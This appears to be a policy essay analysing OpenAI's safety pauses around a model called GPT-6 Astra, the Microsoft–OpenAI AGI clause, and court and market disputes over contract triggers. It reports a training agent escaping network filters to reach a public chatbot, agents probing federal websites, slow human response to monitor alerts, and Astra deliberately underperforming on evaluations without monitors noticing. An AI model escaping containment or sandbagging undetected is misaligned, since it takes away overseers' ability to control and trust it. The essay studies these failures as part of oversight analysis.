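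OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave a figure only for monitoring, which took about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, such as a model's practice attempts in training. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its limits on access would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security holes.

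### Acting before there is proof

OpenAI's trigger on August 7 was precautionary, because the company acted on a doubt. Anthropic had set the best-known precedent in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels. ASL-3 adds protections against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out the need for these protections for every earlier model. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, so it applied them without having established that the model was capable enough to require them.

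A company that waits for proof will often act too late, because a test shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users with better tools may later get more out of it.

How much doubt should be enough depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let q be the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, M the cost of missing it and A the cost of a false alarm. Acting is better on average if

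q × M > (1 − q) × A, which is the same as q > A / (A + M)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act whenever the chance of danger is above 5%, and "we cannot rule it out" is a fair description of a 5% chance. If the two errors are equally bad, it should wait until the chance passes 50%.

A false alarm does fairly little harm when the response is extra safeguards. If Astra had turned out to be harmless, OpenAI would have lost some weeks and some computing power and could then have relaxed its controls. It took only 25 days to conclude that the doubt was justified. Precaution is therefore a sensible basis for a danger threshold, but few boards would accept it for OpenAI's promise to assist a rival, because a mistake there would be far more damaging.

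The company still decides how much doubt it has. A company that badly wanted to carry on could run one more test and report that it had ruled out the danger.

### September: a safeguard fails

The next pause followed a containment failure rather than a new ability. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web during a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. In arguing that the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, according to a company report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then stopped all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools.

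*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause on September 25, a few hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again as other problems emerged.

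The agent's escape also tested the monitoring that OpenAI had introduced in August. The system detected the escape within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for another two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI had said in August that, for its most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this alert was one of those, they missed the target by about two hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This makes stopping faster once someone gives the order, but most of the delay in September probably came from people deciding whether to stop the work.

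OpenAI's condition for resuming was clearer than in August. It had to show that it had closed the gap, and then attack its own system to look for others. *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (凤凰网, 2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that the agents OpenAI used for this found flaws in nearly all the services still connected to the training environment, and that these flaws allowed limited access to the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training with no internet access. Whether a model can reach the internet has a definite answer, unlike whether it is sufficiently aligned.

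### What outsiders could check

日本時事新聞 dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. On October 23, OpenAI announced that training had resumed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If both dates are right, the most capable models had been back in training for three weeks before the public knew.

An outsider following test scores on Epoch AI's index could not have told whether OpenAI had paused. The two-week pause and the eleven-day pause add up to 25 days. The best score on the index has been rising by 14 points a year, so 25 days of lost progress is about one point, and the uncertainty in a single model's score is about twice that.

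*急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, collects reactions to OpenAI's August announcement. Some users asked what evidence they would have, beyond OpenAI's word, that the work was done. Others suspected that "paused for safety" would become the standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly, and 刘 agrees that outsiders would find it hard to tell a safety pause from a failed run.

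OpenAI had a motive to disguise a delay as a safety pause. 刘 reports that OpenAI's revenue grew 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened to $12.3 billion, and that investors were disappointed because Anthropic was growing much faster. A safety pause would look better to those investors than a failed training run. But OpenAI's financial position would also make a real pause more expensive, so these figures don't show whether it paused for safety.

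The timing also doesn't show whether the paused run was going badly, because outsiders would have seen the same events either way. That run was for models after Astra, and Sam Altman had said that the pause would affect later releases. OpenAI released Astra 16 days after the August announcement, which shows only that Astra itself had no serious trouble.

I find the September pause much harder to explain as a cover story, because OpenAI had to admit that its own controls had failed. It also disclosed a flaw in widely used software, which other people could examine. The AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research wrote separate reports on the July break-in. All this is good evidence that the problems were real. To show that OpenAI stopped training because of them, an auditor would need records of chip use and the suspended run's results up to the day it stopped. If the run had been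 on schedule until then, the suspicion of a cover story would be wrong.

A company that can pass off an ordinary delay as restraint gets credit, without giving anything up, for keeping its promise to stand down. Its rivals then have less reason to believe a real pause.

### The clause about less careful rivals

OpenAI's danger thresholds depend partly on its competitors. The framework's "Marginal risk" section allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires if another frontier developer produces a High or Critical system without comparable protections. This relative trigger reduces restraint, whereas Anthropic's commitments about competitors can only add to its obligations.

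Before lowering its own safeguards, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and say publicly that it is making the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information that supports this claim. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a summary issued the same day as the framework, mentions only a rival that "releases" such a system, while the framework also covers a rival that merely develops one.

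OpenAI's rule puts the burden of proof in the right place, because its safeguards stay as they are if it is unsure about a rival, whereas Anthropic's uncertainty about its rivals removes its duty to delay. The public acknowledgment is also valuable because it would let critics respond. The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival is worth much less, since it is very easy to meet when the rival has almost none.

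The clause rests on the argument that one company's caution achieves little once the danger is available elsewhere. This is reasonable for misuse, because a criminal who can already use a rival's unguarded model gains little from OpenAI's. The argument is poor when the model itself might do harm, because each badly contained model adds its own risk. Suppose a rival's model has a 2% chance per year of escaping and doing severe harm, and OpenAI's would have the same chance if the company relaxed its safeguards. The yearly chance that at least one of them does so would be 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or just under 4%, almost double the risk from the rival's model alone. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents involving a model's own behavior rather than misuse.

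OpenAI did not mention the clause in its August and September statements about Astra. Even without the clause, the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI attached none of the clause's conditions to that step, so a rival's carelessness could lower OpenAI's standard for safeguards without any announcement.

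### Testing one's own model

OpenAI could test Astra directly, which it could not have done with a rival's unreleased model. It therefore went from suspicion to a finding in less than a month, and other experts could in principle reproduce its evidence. OpenAI had also said it would let government agencies and AI safety organizations test the model.

That advantage may shrink as models improve. OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose in an evaluation, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. This evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI's evaluations found Astra less likely than Sol overall to break safety and security restrictions. But if a company cannot detect deliberate underperformance,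 it cannot be sure that a low score means a weak model.

The larger weakness is that OpenAI judges itself. It wrote the thresholds, ran the tests and decided that its safeguards were good enough to release Astra, all while it was losing money and trailing Anthropic in revenue. Outsiders aren't sure how many people at the company still do this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies. An outside tester could confirm that Astra is dangerous by repeating the browser attack. But deciding whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that danger means judging how much risk is acceptable, and the framework leaves that judgment to the chief executive unless the board steps in.

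## The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

From 2019 to 2026, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Their agreement is the only binding contract known to have used AGI as a trigger. It didn't require either company to stop building AI, so it was not a promise to stand down. But unlike the promises in the earlier sections, it had a counterparty, Microsoft, that stood to lose billions of dollars if OpenAI applied the trigger wrongly. The companies used three versions of the trigger before dropping it.

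| Version | Test for AGI | Decider | Effect on Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | No rights to AGI |
| 2023, as reported | The same, plus the ability to earn about $100 billion for early investors | Not reported | Probably the same |
| October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI declares AGI and an expert panel verifies it | Loses exclusivity, a share of revenue and access to research methods, but keeps the models through 2032 |
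| April 2026 | None | None | Licence and payments run to fixed dates |

### The board's decision

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The contract became public seven years later, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies. Its definition of AGI, quoted in *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), is the same as the one in OpenAI's Charter, except that it is in the singular, and it has the same gaps.

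OpenAI's public description of its structure, quoted by Fortune (2024), filled one of those gaps by specifying who decides: "the board determines when we've attained AGI". AGI would fall outside Microsoft's licences. Willison takes this to mean that Microsoft would have lost all its commercial rights. OpenAI's wording better fits a narrower reading, in which Microsoft kept its rights to the older models but got none from AGI onwards. That would still have been very expensive for Microsoft, because an old model loses most of its commercial value once a much better one is on sale. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 that access to the technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026).

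OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, and OpenAI's own board made the decision. OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft, rather than the law, probably restrained the board. Microsoft supplied OpenAI with $13 billion and custom-built supercomputers, and if the board had declared AGI on thin evidence, OpenAI might have lost its main supplier before it could find another.

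The board was not entirely free of Microsoft's influence either. Microsoft had the most to lose from a declaration of AGI, yet it helped to vet the people who would make it. After the directors removed Altman in November 2023, he and Microsoft's executives discussed who should replace them. Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and OpenAI later appointed another person he had suggested. The technology news site GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, calls Microsoft's role "something closer to a shadow veto". According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that OpenAI's people had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it.

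### A hundred billion dollars

In 2023 the companies signed a new, unpublished agreement. The Information later reported, in a passage Willison quotes, that under it OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says this test was added to the older definition, so a system would have had to meet both.

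The sum makes more sense as protection for investors than as a measure of intelligence. At the time, OpenAI limited how much its investors could earn. Under the new test, Microsoft would lose access to new technology at about the time OpenAI could pay Microsoft everything it was due. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) cites planning documents from early 2023 showing that Microsoft expected to receive most of the sum. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in 2019 that the limit was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining".

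The limit may also have been rising. According to GeekWire, a footnote to Microsoft's projection showed a 20% annual increase starting in 2025. If that increase applied to the limit, and the profit required by the AGI test rose with it, the required profit would have doubled in about four years (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). OpenAI could then have improved its models every year while getting further from meeting the contract's definition of AGI.

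This version heavily favored Microsoft, because OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029 and so was unlikely to be able to declare AGI early. The Decoder adds that, according to one source, Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, which would make a declaration even less of a threat to Microsoft. That seems to conflict with the testimony that Microsoft had no rights after AGI until the 2025 restructuring.

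A profit test has the advantage that accountants can audit profits. But the reported wording covers the *ability* to generate profits, and an auditor cannot check money that a company has not yet earned. OpenAI could have argued, while losing billions of dollars a quarter, that its newest model would eventually generate $100 billion in profits. A court would then have had to choose between forecasts, and forecasts about OpenAI tend to favor the side that commissions them. GeekWire reports that in the 2025 negotiations, Microsoft's bank valued the company at $122 billion to $177 billion, while OpenAI's bank valued it at $353 billion.

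Profit is also a poor measure of capability. A company could earn $100 billion from advertising on a chatbot that is no better than a person at most jobs, which would be a false alarm if profit were the only test. It could also build a system that outperforms people at nearly everything and earn very little, because rivals with similar systems had driven prices down. Heavy research spending might bring AGI closer, but it would delay the trigger by reducing profits.

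Outsiders could not have known this at the time. In July 2024, when the profit test had apparently been in force for over a year, Fortune still quoted OpenAI's statement that the board would decide. The board may have kept the power to decide, but with far less discretion than that statement implied.

### The expert panel

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement. If OpenAI declared AGI, "an independent expert panel" would now have to verify the declaration, which would have fewer consequences than under the previous agreement.

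| What Microsoft had | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and exclusive sale of access to its models through Microsoft's Azure cloud | At AGI |
| A share of OpenAI's revenue | When the panel verified AGI |
| OpenAI's confidential research methods, including models meant only for internal use | When the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first |
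| A licence to models and products, now including those built after AGI | At the end of 2032, whether or not AGI had arrived |

OpenAI still gained from an early finding and Microsoft from a late one. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue was 20%, and OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At that level, if the share applied to all revenue, each month without a verified declaration would have been worth about $450 million to Microsoft. Either company could easily have afforded years of litigation over the panel's work.

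TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* explains that OpenAI could no longer declare AGI unilaterally. This change removed the worst flaw of the 2019 version. But the companies' announcement described the panel that would verify a declaration in only one sentence. They did not disclose who would sit on it, who would choose the members, what evidence it could demand, what standard it would apply or how long it could take. In February 2026 they said the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged but did not publish it, so it is unclear whether the $100 billion test was still in force.

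Each of those omissions could have caused a separate dispute. Many people qualified to judge a frontier model have worked for an AI company, own shares in one or hope for a grant from one. The two companies could each have picked one member and had those two pick a third, as parties to commercial arbitration often do, but then the third member would in effect have decided whether AGI existed.

Access to evidence would have been an unusual problem here, because OpenAI had a reason to make its model look as strong as possible. It would have wanted the panel to see its best unreleased system, running with the most helpful software. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 later showed how much that choice matters. If the panel could see only what OpenAI chose to show, it would have struggled to challenge that choice. Microsoft would have wanted the panel to see the model's failures.

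The standard is the hardest of the three. Experts who agreed on every test result could still disagree about whether "most economically valuable work" includes manual labor, or whether a model outperforms an accountant if it is faster and cheaper but makes one disastrous mistake a year. A panel with the authority to settle such disputes is useful if both sides accept its decision, but the standard itself remains ambiguous.

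The panel also could not act until OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. If OpenAI had built AGI and preferred not to say so, nobody else could have asked the panel to look. Requiring both OpenAI's declaration and the panel's agreement would have made false alarms rarer and missed triggers more common. That tradeoff is reasonable in a commercial contract, where a late finding mainly moves money from one company to the other, but it would be a bad one for a promise to stand down.

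Under another term, which is closer to the subject of standing down, Microsoft could "now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties". This implies that earlier agreements had restricted it. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* calls this one of the most significant changes in the deal. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before AGI was declared, its models had to stay within limits on computing power. Those limits were far above what developers then used to train leading models, so they were unlikely to hold Microsoft back soon. Engineers can at least measure computing power, and the companies chose to limit it where they needed to know in advance what Microsoft was allowed to build.

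### What the ambiguity was worth

An unclear trigger can be valuable in negotiations even if nobody ever uses it. Suppose Microsoft valued its access to technology after AGI at $50 billion and saw a 10% chance that OpenAI would declare AGI early and win in court. Removing the clause would then have been worth $5 billion to Microsoft, even if engineers at both companies thought AGI was many years away. A test that OpenAI's models clearly failed would have reduced that chance, and OpenAI's leverage, to almost nothing. The profit test may have removed most of this leverage, which would help explain why Microsoft wanted it.

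Microsoft had leverage of its own in 2025 because OpenAI could not restructure without its consent. OpenAI wanted to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and a large investment led by SoftBank depended on its doing so by the end of the year. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, up to $10 billion was at stake. GeekWire found an OpenAI memo from June 2019 showing that Microsoft's first investment gave it the right to approve mergers and changes to OpenAI's structure. The memo also supports Dario Amodei's account of the merger provision he discovered that month.

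In the talks, Microsoft got rights to models built after AGI, no limit on its returns, a stake worth about $135 billion and a commitment from OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of cloud services. OpenAI got its restructuring, the freedom to buy computing power from others without offering Microsoft the business first, and permission to develop some products with other companies. The AGI clause's effect on this outcome is hard to isolate, because Microsoft's veto and OpenAI's deadline could explain most of it. But Microsoft used the talks to protect itself against a declaration of AGI, which suggests that it took the risk seriously.

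The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* reports that the arrangement "chafed with both sides" and compares it to early catastrophe bonds, whose vague terms also led to bitter disputes.

### April 2026 and the claims that followed

On February 27, 2026, while announcing new funding and partners, OpenAI said its terms with Microsoft had not changed. On April 27, it announced an agreement that changed them substantially (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

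OpenAI did not mention AGI in the announcement. Willison inferred from that last phrase that the clause was no longer in force, and The Verge, a technology news site, reached the same conclusion. They are almost certainly right about the payments and the main licence. Under the October terms, Microsoft's access to confidential research methods was also to end if the panel verified AGI. The announcement does not cover that access, so part of the clause may remain in the unpublished contract.

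The replacement terms are dates and a sum of money, so no panel is needed to interpret them. Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) puts OpenAI's revenue share payments at 20%. GeekWire relays a report that the payments are capped at $38 billion, which at 20% corresponds to $190 billion of revenue. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models, but a declaration of AGI could no longer stop the payments. OpenAI could now sell through Amazon and possibly Google. Ending exclusivity was one of the main things a verified declaration would have given OpenAI, and it got this without having to prove anything about AGI.

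A little over four months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its leaders spoke of AGI as having arrived or nearly arrived. The two events may be connected. While the clause was in force, lawyers for either company could have used a remark like Greg Brockman's in a dispute over very large sums, so executives had good reason to be careful with the word. By September most of that reason was gone. The claims are therefore weaker evidence of a technical breakthrough than they would have been a year earlier.

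The timing suggests, if anything, that OpenAI did not drop the clause because it expected to announce AGI. If OpenAI had expected a panel to confirm AGI by September, it would have had a strong reason to keep the October terms, since confirmation would have ended its payments to Microsoft. OpenAI either doubted that the panel would agree, or thought that a cap and the freedom to sell elsewhere were worth more than the chance of ending those payments. Microsoft may have wanted the change because it feared a declaration, but no public document shows this. The new agreement came one day after the principles that left out OpenAI's promise to assist a rival, but there is no evidence that OpenAI planned the two changes together.

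The three versions of the clause would have treated Astra differently. Under the 2019 terms, OpenAI's board could have declared AGI that week, and Microsoft would have had to sue to challenge the decision. Under the profit test, OpenAI would have had great difficulty making its case because its losses were so large. Under the October 2025 terms, the outcome would have depended on a panel whose members and standard the companies never disclosed.

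## How courts and markets have handled disputed contract triggers

Microsoft and OpenAI dropped their AGI clause before anyone had to apply it. Other companies and investors have had to resolve whether a contract trigger was met, with large sums at stake. The four disputes below involve a vague standard, an exact formula, a public authority, and a buyer whose own conduct determined whether it had to pay.

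| Contract | Condition in dispute | Who decided | How long the answer took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresenius's agreement to buy Akorn | A "material adverse effect" on Akorn | The Delaware courts | 7½ months from Fresenius's withdrawal |
| World Bank pandemic bonds | Numerical limits on deaths, spread and growth | A modelling firm applying a formula | 3½ months from the official start of the outbreak |
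| Credit Suisse bonds | A "viability event" at the bank | The Swiss regulator, then a court | One day for the order, 2½ years for the first judgment |
| Johnson & Johnson's purchase of Auris | Approval of surgical robots | The Delaware courts, judging the buyer's conduct | 5 years and 3 months from the lawsuit |

### A vague standard: Akorn and Fresenius

In April 2017 the German healthcare group Fresenius agreed to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, for $4.3 billion. As in most such agreements, Fresenius could withdraw if Akorn suffered a "material adverse effect" before closing. The agreement did not say how large a decline had to be, or how long it had to last, to qualify.

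Akorn's results then worsened sharply. In each of the four quarters from April 2017, its revenue was 27% to 34% lower than a year earlier, and its operating income was at least 84% lower. Fresenius withdrew in April 2018, and Akorn sued to make it complete the purchase. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many of America's large business disputes, ruled for Fresenius that October. He found that the decline had lasted a full year, showed no sign of ending, and came mainly from Akorn's own problems, such as new competitors for its best-selling drugs. Laster separately found that Akorn had misstated its compliance with drug regulations. He put the cost of that problem at about $900 million, or 21% of the company's value in the deal.

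The Delaware Supreme Court agreed in December 2018 in a three-page order, issued two days after the parties submitted the case (*Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG*, 2018). Slack and Glasser point out in *Material Adverse Effect Clauses and the Delaware Supreme Court* that the justices wrote that the evidence "adequately supports" the two findings of a material adverse effect but simply "supports" two other findings, which may signal some hesitation.

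Before the 2018 Akorn decision, no Delaware court had let a buyer out of a merger because the target had suffered a material adverse effect. In earlier cases judges made the buyer close, often despite a significant fall in the target's value (Leinwand, Langston and McDonald, 2018, *Akorn v. Fresenius*). Many deal lawyers had come to believe that courts would never find a material adverse effect (Slack and Glasser, 2018, *The Material Adverse Effect Landscape after Akorn v. Fresenius*). The buyer normally has to prove its case, and Delaware judges ask whether the damage to earnings will last for years rather than months. Merger agreements also usually leave the buyer with the risk of an industry-wide downturn. Judges have reason to be strict, because a buyer that regrets its price will be tempted to claim that any bad quarter is a material adverse effect.

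A judge deciding whether an AI company had a "significant lead" might well borrow the idea that a change must last to count. Anthropic would then have had no obligation in November 2026, because its measured lead on Epoch's index disappeared in eight days, whereas Akorn's decline had lasted a year. Yet a lead of a few months could allow time for a lot of safety work. Careful judges apply vague wording only to extreme cases, so a company that wants its promise to apply sooner should specify how large the lead must be and how long it must last.

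Deciding whether someone is "close to AGI" would also require the judge to forecast. Laster did this when he estimated what Akorn's regulatory failures would cost, but he could draw on the drug industry's long experience of fixing such failures, and there is no comparable experience yet for AGI.

### An exact formula: the World Bank's pandemic bonds

In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds that paid high interest, but buyers could lose their money in a pandemic, and the bank would then give it to poor countries. The bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, told an audience that year that cash would go out "with the first case" of Ebola. Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020) reports that the actual terms filled a 386-page prospectus and describes them as an attempt to automate a usually political decision.

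*Pandemic bonds* (2021), by the British Government Actuary's Department, gives the main conditions. Next Finance gives the higher death count that applied to the safer of the two bond classes. China counted as a developing country under the terms, so the early conditions were easy to meet.

| Condition | Threshold | When COVID-19 met it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | More than 250 | January 2020 |
| Deaths in developing countries | 250 for the riskier class, more than 2,500 for the safer class | About February 1 and late February |
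| Spread | More than 20 deaths in a second country | End of February, in Iran |
| Waiting period | 12 weeks from the start of the outbreak | March 23 |
| Confirmed cases | At least 20% of all cases | By early April |
| Growth | A positive growth rate in developing countries' cases | March 31, confirmed on April 17 |

The waiting period for the World Bank's pandemic bonds began on December 31, 2019, and the modelling firm AIR Worldwide could not report on case growth before April 9, according to Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank’s pandemic bond?*. On that day AIR found that cases in the eligible countries were not growing exponentially, so the bonds did not pay. By then the virus had killed more than 100,000 people, and the World Health Organization had called it a pandemic a month earlier, according to Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank's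 pandemic bonds*.

The obstacle was China's success in containing the virus. DBRS Morningstar's *Growth Rate of Eligible Coronavirus Cases Is the Last Hurdle* explains that the calculation covered a rolling 12-week period, which still included China's large early outbreak and its levelling off after mid-February. Suppose China reports 20,000 new cases in week 6 and 500 in week 12, while the other eligible countries together go from 50 to 15,000. The combined figure falls from 20,050 to 15,500, which hides the 300-fold growth outside China that the condition was meant to detect.

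DBRS Morningstar, a credit rating agency, did not expect the growth condition to be met until late May. AIR reported on April 17 that the outbreak had met every condition. The World Bank put the date they were met at March 31, according to Central Banking's *World Bank pays out after triggering pandemic bonds*. AIR's first report, nine days after that date, had found that the conditions were not all met, presumably because it used older figures. So even rating specialists with the full prospectus misjudged the date by about two months. At the end of April the bank allocated about $195 million to more than 60 of the world's poorest countries. Investors in the riskier class lost all $95 million, and those in the safer class lost $37.5 million. The rest came from swap contracts on similar terms.

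The delay may have done less harm than the headlines suggested. When the conditions were met, the poorest countries had only 4,653 cases, 0.62% of the world total, so the money reached most of them before the worst of their outbreaks. But money for preparation helps most when it comes early, and the waiting period alone ruled out any payment before late March. A similar problem had arisen with Ebola. By December 2018, deaths in the Democratic Republic of Congo were high enough for a 30% payout on the riskier bonds, Artemis reports, but the disease had not spread far enough across borders to trigger it.

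Waiting periods and growth tests are meant to prevent false alarms, but AI could advance a lot before they were met. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, it grows by about 70% in 12 weeks. It would almost double in the 108 days between the official start of the outbreak and AIR's second report. A formula for "close to AGI" could also repeat the mistake with China. If it used a simple average of many tests, old tests on which models already score nearly 100% would keep the average from rising much, even as scores on the hard tests shot up. The drafters of such a formula should try it on several imagined futures, including some with very uneven progress, before anyone signs it.

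The contract made AIR's findings final and binding on both the World Bank and the investors. That provision is worth copying because it left little to dispute afterwards.

### A named authority: the Credit Suisse bonds

Credit Suisse had issued Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds. Regulators let a bank count these bonds as capital because their holders can lose everything in a crisis that the contract describes. On March 19, 2023, while the Swiss government was arranging for UBS to take over the failing bank, the financial regulator FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off all of its AT1 bonds. They were worth about 16.5 billion Swiss francs, according to the law firm Borel & Barbey (2025).

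The bonds' terms allowed a write-off after a "viability event", and FINMA treated the state's emergency support for the bank as one. FINMA also relied on a power that the government had added to an emergency ordinance that same day. Whatever its legal merits, FINMA's write-off order worked quickly. Reuters' *How Credit Suisse's CoCos could rise from the dead* (2025) explains that the write-off gave UBS equity to absorb losses and legal charges during the merger.

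More than two years later, the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the write-off lacked a legal basis, according to its *Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023* (2025). JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025) reports that the judges found no viability event had occurred, because Credit Suisse was sufficiently capitalized in March 2023 and met its regulatory requirements. They also found the emergency power unconstitutional. Credit Suisse was in trouble because depositors were withdrawing their money, and a bank can run out of cash while its capital is adequate. FINMA faced a real emergency, but on the court's reading it did not meet the contract's trigger for a write-off.

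The judgment is dated October 1, 2025, and the court published it on October 14. FINMA (2025) announced the next day that it would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court. In this partial ruling, the judges revoked FINMA's order but had not yet decided whether to reverse the write-off itself. The ruling was the first in about 360 proceedings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finma to Appeal Court Decision on Credit Suisse AT1s* (2025). On October 22 the court suspended the others until the Federal Supreme Court rules (*Suspension of AT1 cases*, 2025). Reuters reported that claims on the written-off bonds rose to a third of the bonds' face value after the judgment, so investors thought compensation was possible but far from certain.

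FINMA and AIR were both outside deciders, but only AIR's finding was final. Payment under the pandemic bonds depended on AIR's answer, whereas the Credit Suisse bonds depended on whether the event had really happened, so a court could check FINMA's answer against the contract. Anyone who gives a regulator the power to find that a company is "far ahead" has to choose between these arrangements. If the finding is final, a mistake can't be corrected, but if a court can review it, a company that stopped may learn two years later that it need not have, too late for anyone to restore its competitive position.

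I think the best compromise is to make the finding final for a delay of a few weeks, but let the company appeal before any longer delay. The drafters should also give the regulator a separate power to deal with dangerous models. Without that power, an official alarmed by a model's behavior may interpret "close to AGI" broadly enough to cover that model.

### A trigger in the payer's hands: Johnson & Johnson and Auris

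In 2019 Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a developer of surgical robots. It paid $3.4 billion at once and promised up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached ten milestones, eight of them regulatory approvals. Lawyers call such deferred payments earnouts. After the purchase, J&J controlled the robots and would owe more money if they succeeded.

Auris's negotiators saw this danger and obtained two protections, which the Delaware Supreme Court's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026) describes. J&J had to pursue the regulatory milestones with the effort it usually gave its own "priority" devices. It also could not act intending to avoid a payment, or let the cost of the payments influence its decisions.

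J&J paid none of the $2.35 billion. Fortis Advisors, representing Auris's former shareholders, sued in October 2020, and Vice Chancellor Lori Will ruled for it in September 2024. She found that within days of closing, J&J made Auris's main robot, iPlatform, compete against J&J's own robot, Verb. Auris took more than 80 people off its development plan to prepare. iPlatform won, but J&J then merged the two projects, even though it had forecast that this would delay development by a year. When J&J's chief executive asked why the combined robot was worth less than the two separately, the finance chief replied that the figures improved after accounting for what would happen to the milestone payments. In 2020 J&J wrote the milestones down to zero and recorded a gain of about $984 million. It had done none of this with Velys, its one comparable priority robot.

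To set damages, Will multiplied each missed iPlatform payment by the chance of approval that the two sides had expected at the time of the deal. The first was worth $400 million at 75%, and five others were worth $150 million each at 80%:

0.75 × $400 million + 0.80 × 5 × $150 million = $900 million

The judge also awarded damages for fraud, because J&J's deal team had learned that a patient had died in a related study, and ten days later the company's chief executive described another milestone as nearly certain. With interest, the total was just over $1 billion.

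The Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of this in January 2026 but removed the damages for the first milestone. The contract required approval through "510(k) premarket notification", a relatively quick route for devices similar to ones already on sale. In August 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) closed that route to first-generation surgical robots. J&J's analysts expected the alternative, called De Novo, to add only 60 days, well within the time allowed, so Will had treated De Novo approval as equivalent. The Supreme Court disagreed because the parties had named one route and the FDA had already warned Auris that it might not be available. On January 26 the trial court entered a final judgment of about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), which represented Fortis.

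The justices cited two earlier cases that would worry anyone relying on an AI company's promise. In one, a partner had agreed not to compete in "Cellular Service", as defined by the licences that existed at the time, and the court would not extend the ban to a new kind of mobile phone licence. A promise that names today's tests or today's kind of model could similarly fail to cover later ones. In the other case, Glaxo owed royalties until certain patent claims expired, but the contract excluded any claim that had been "disclaimed". Glaxo disclaimed a key patent to stop paying, and the court allowed it.

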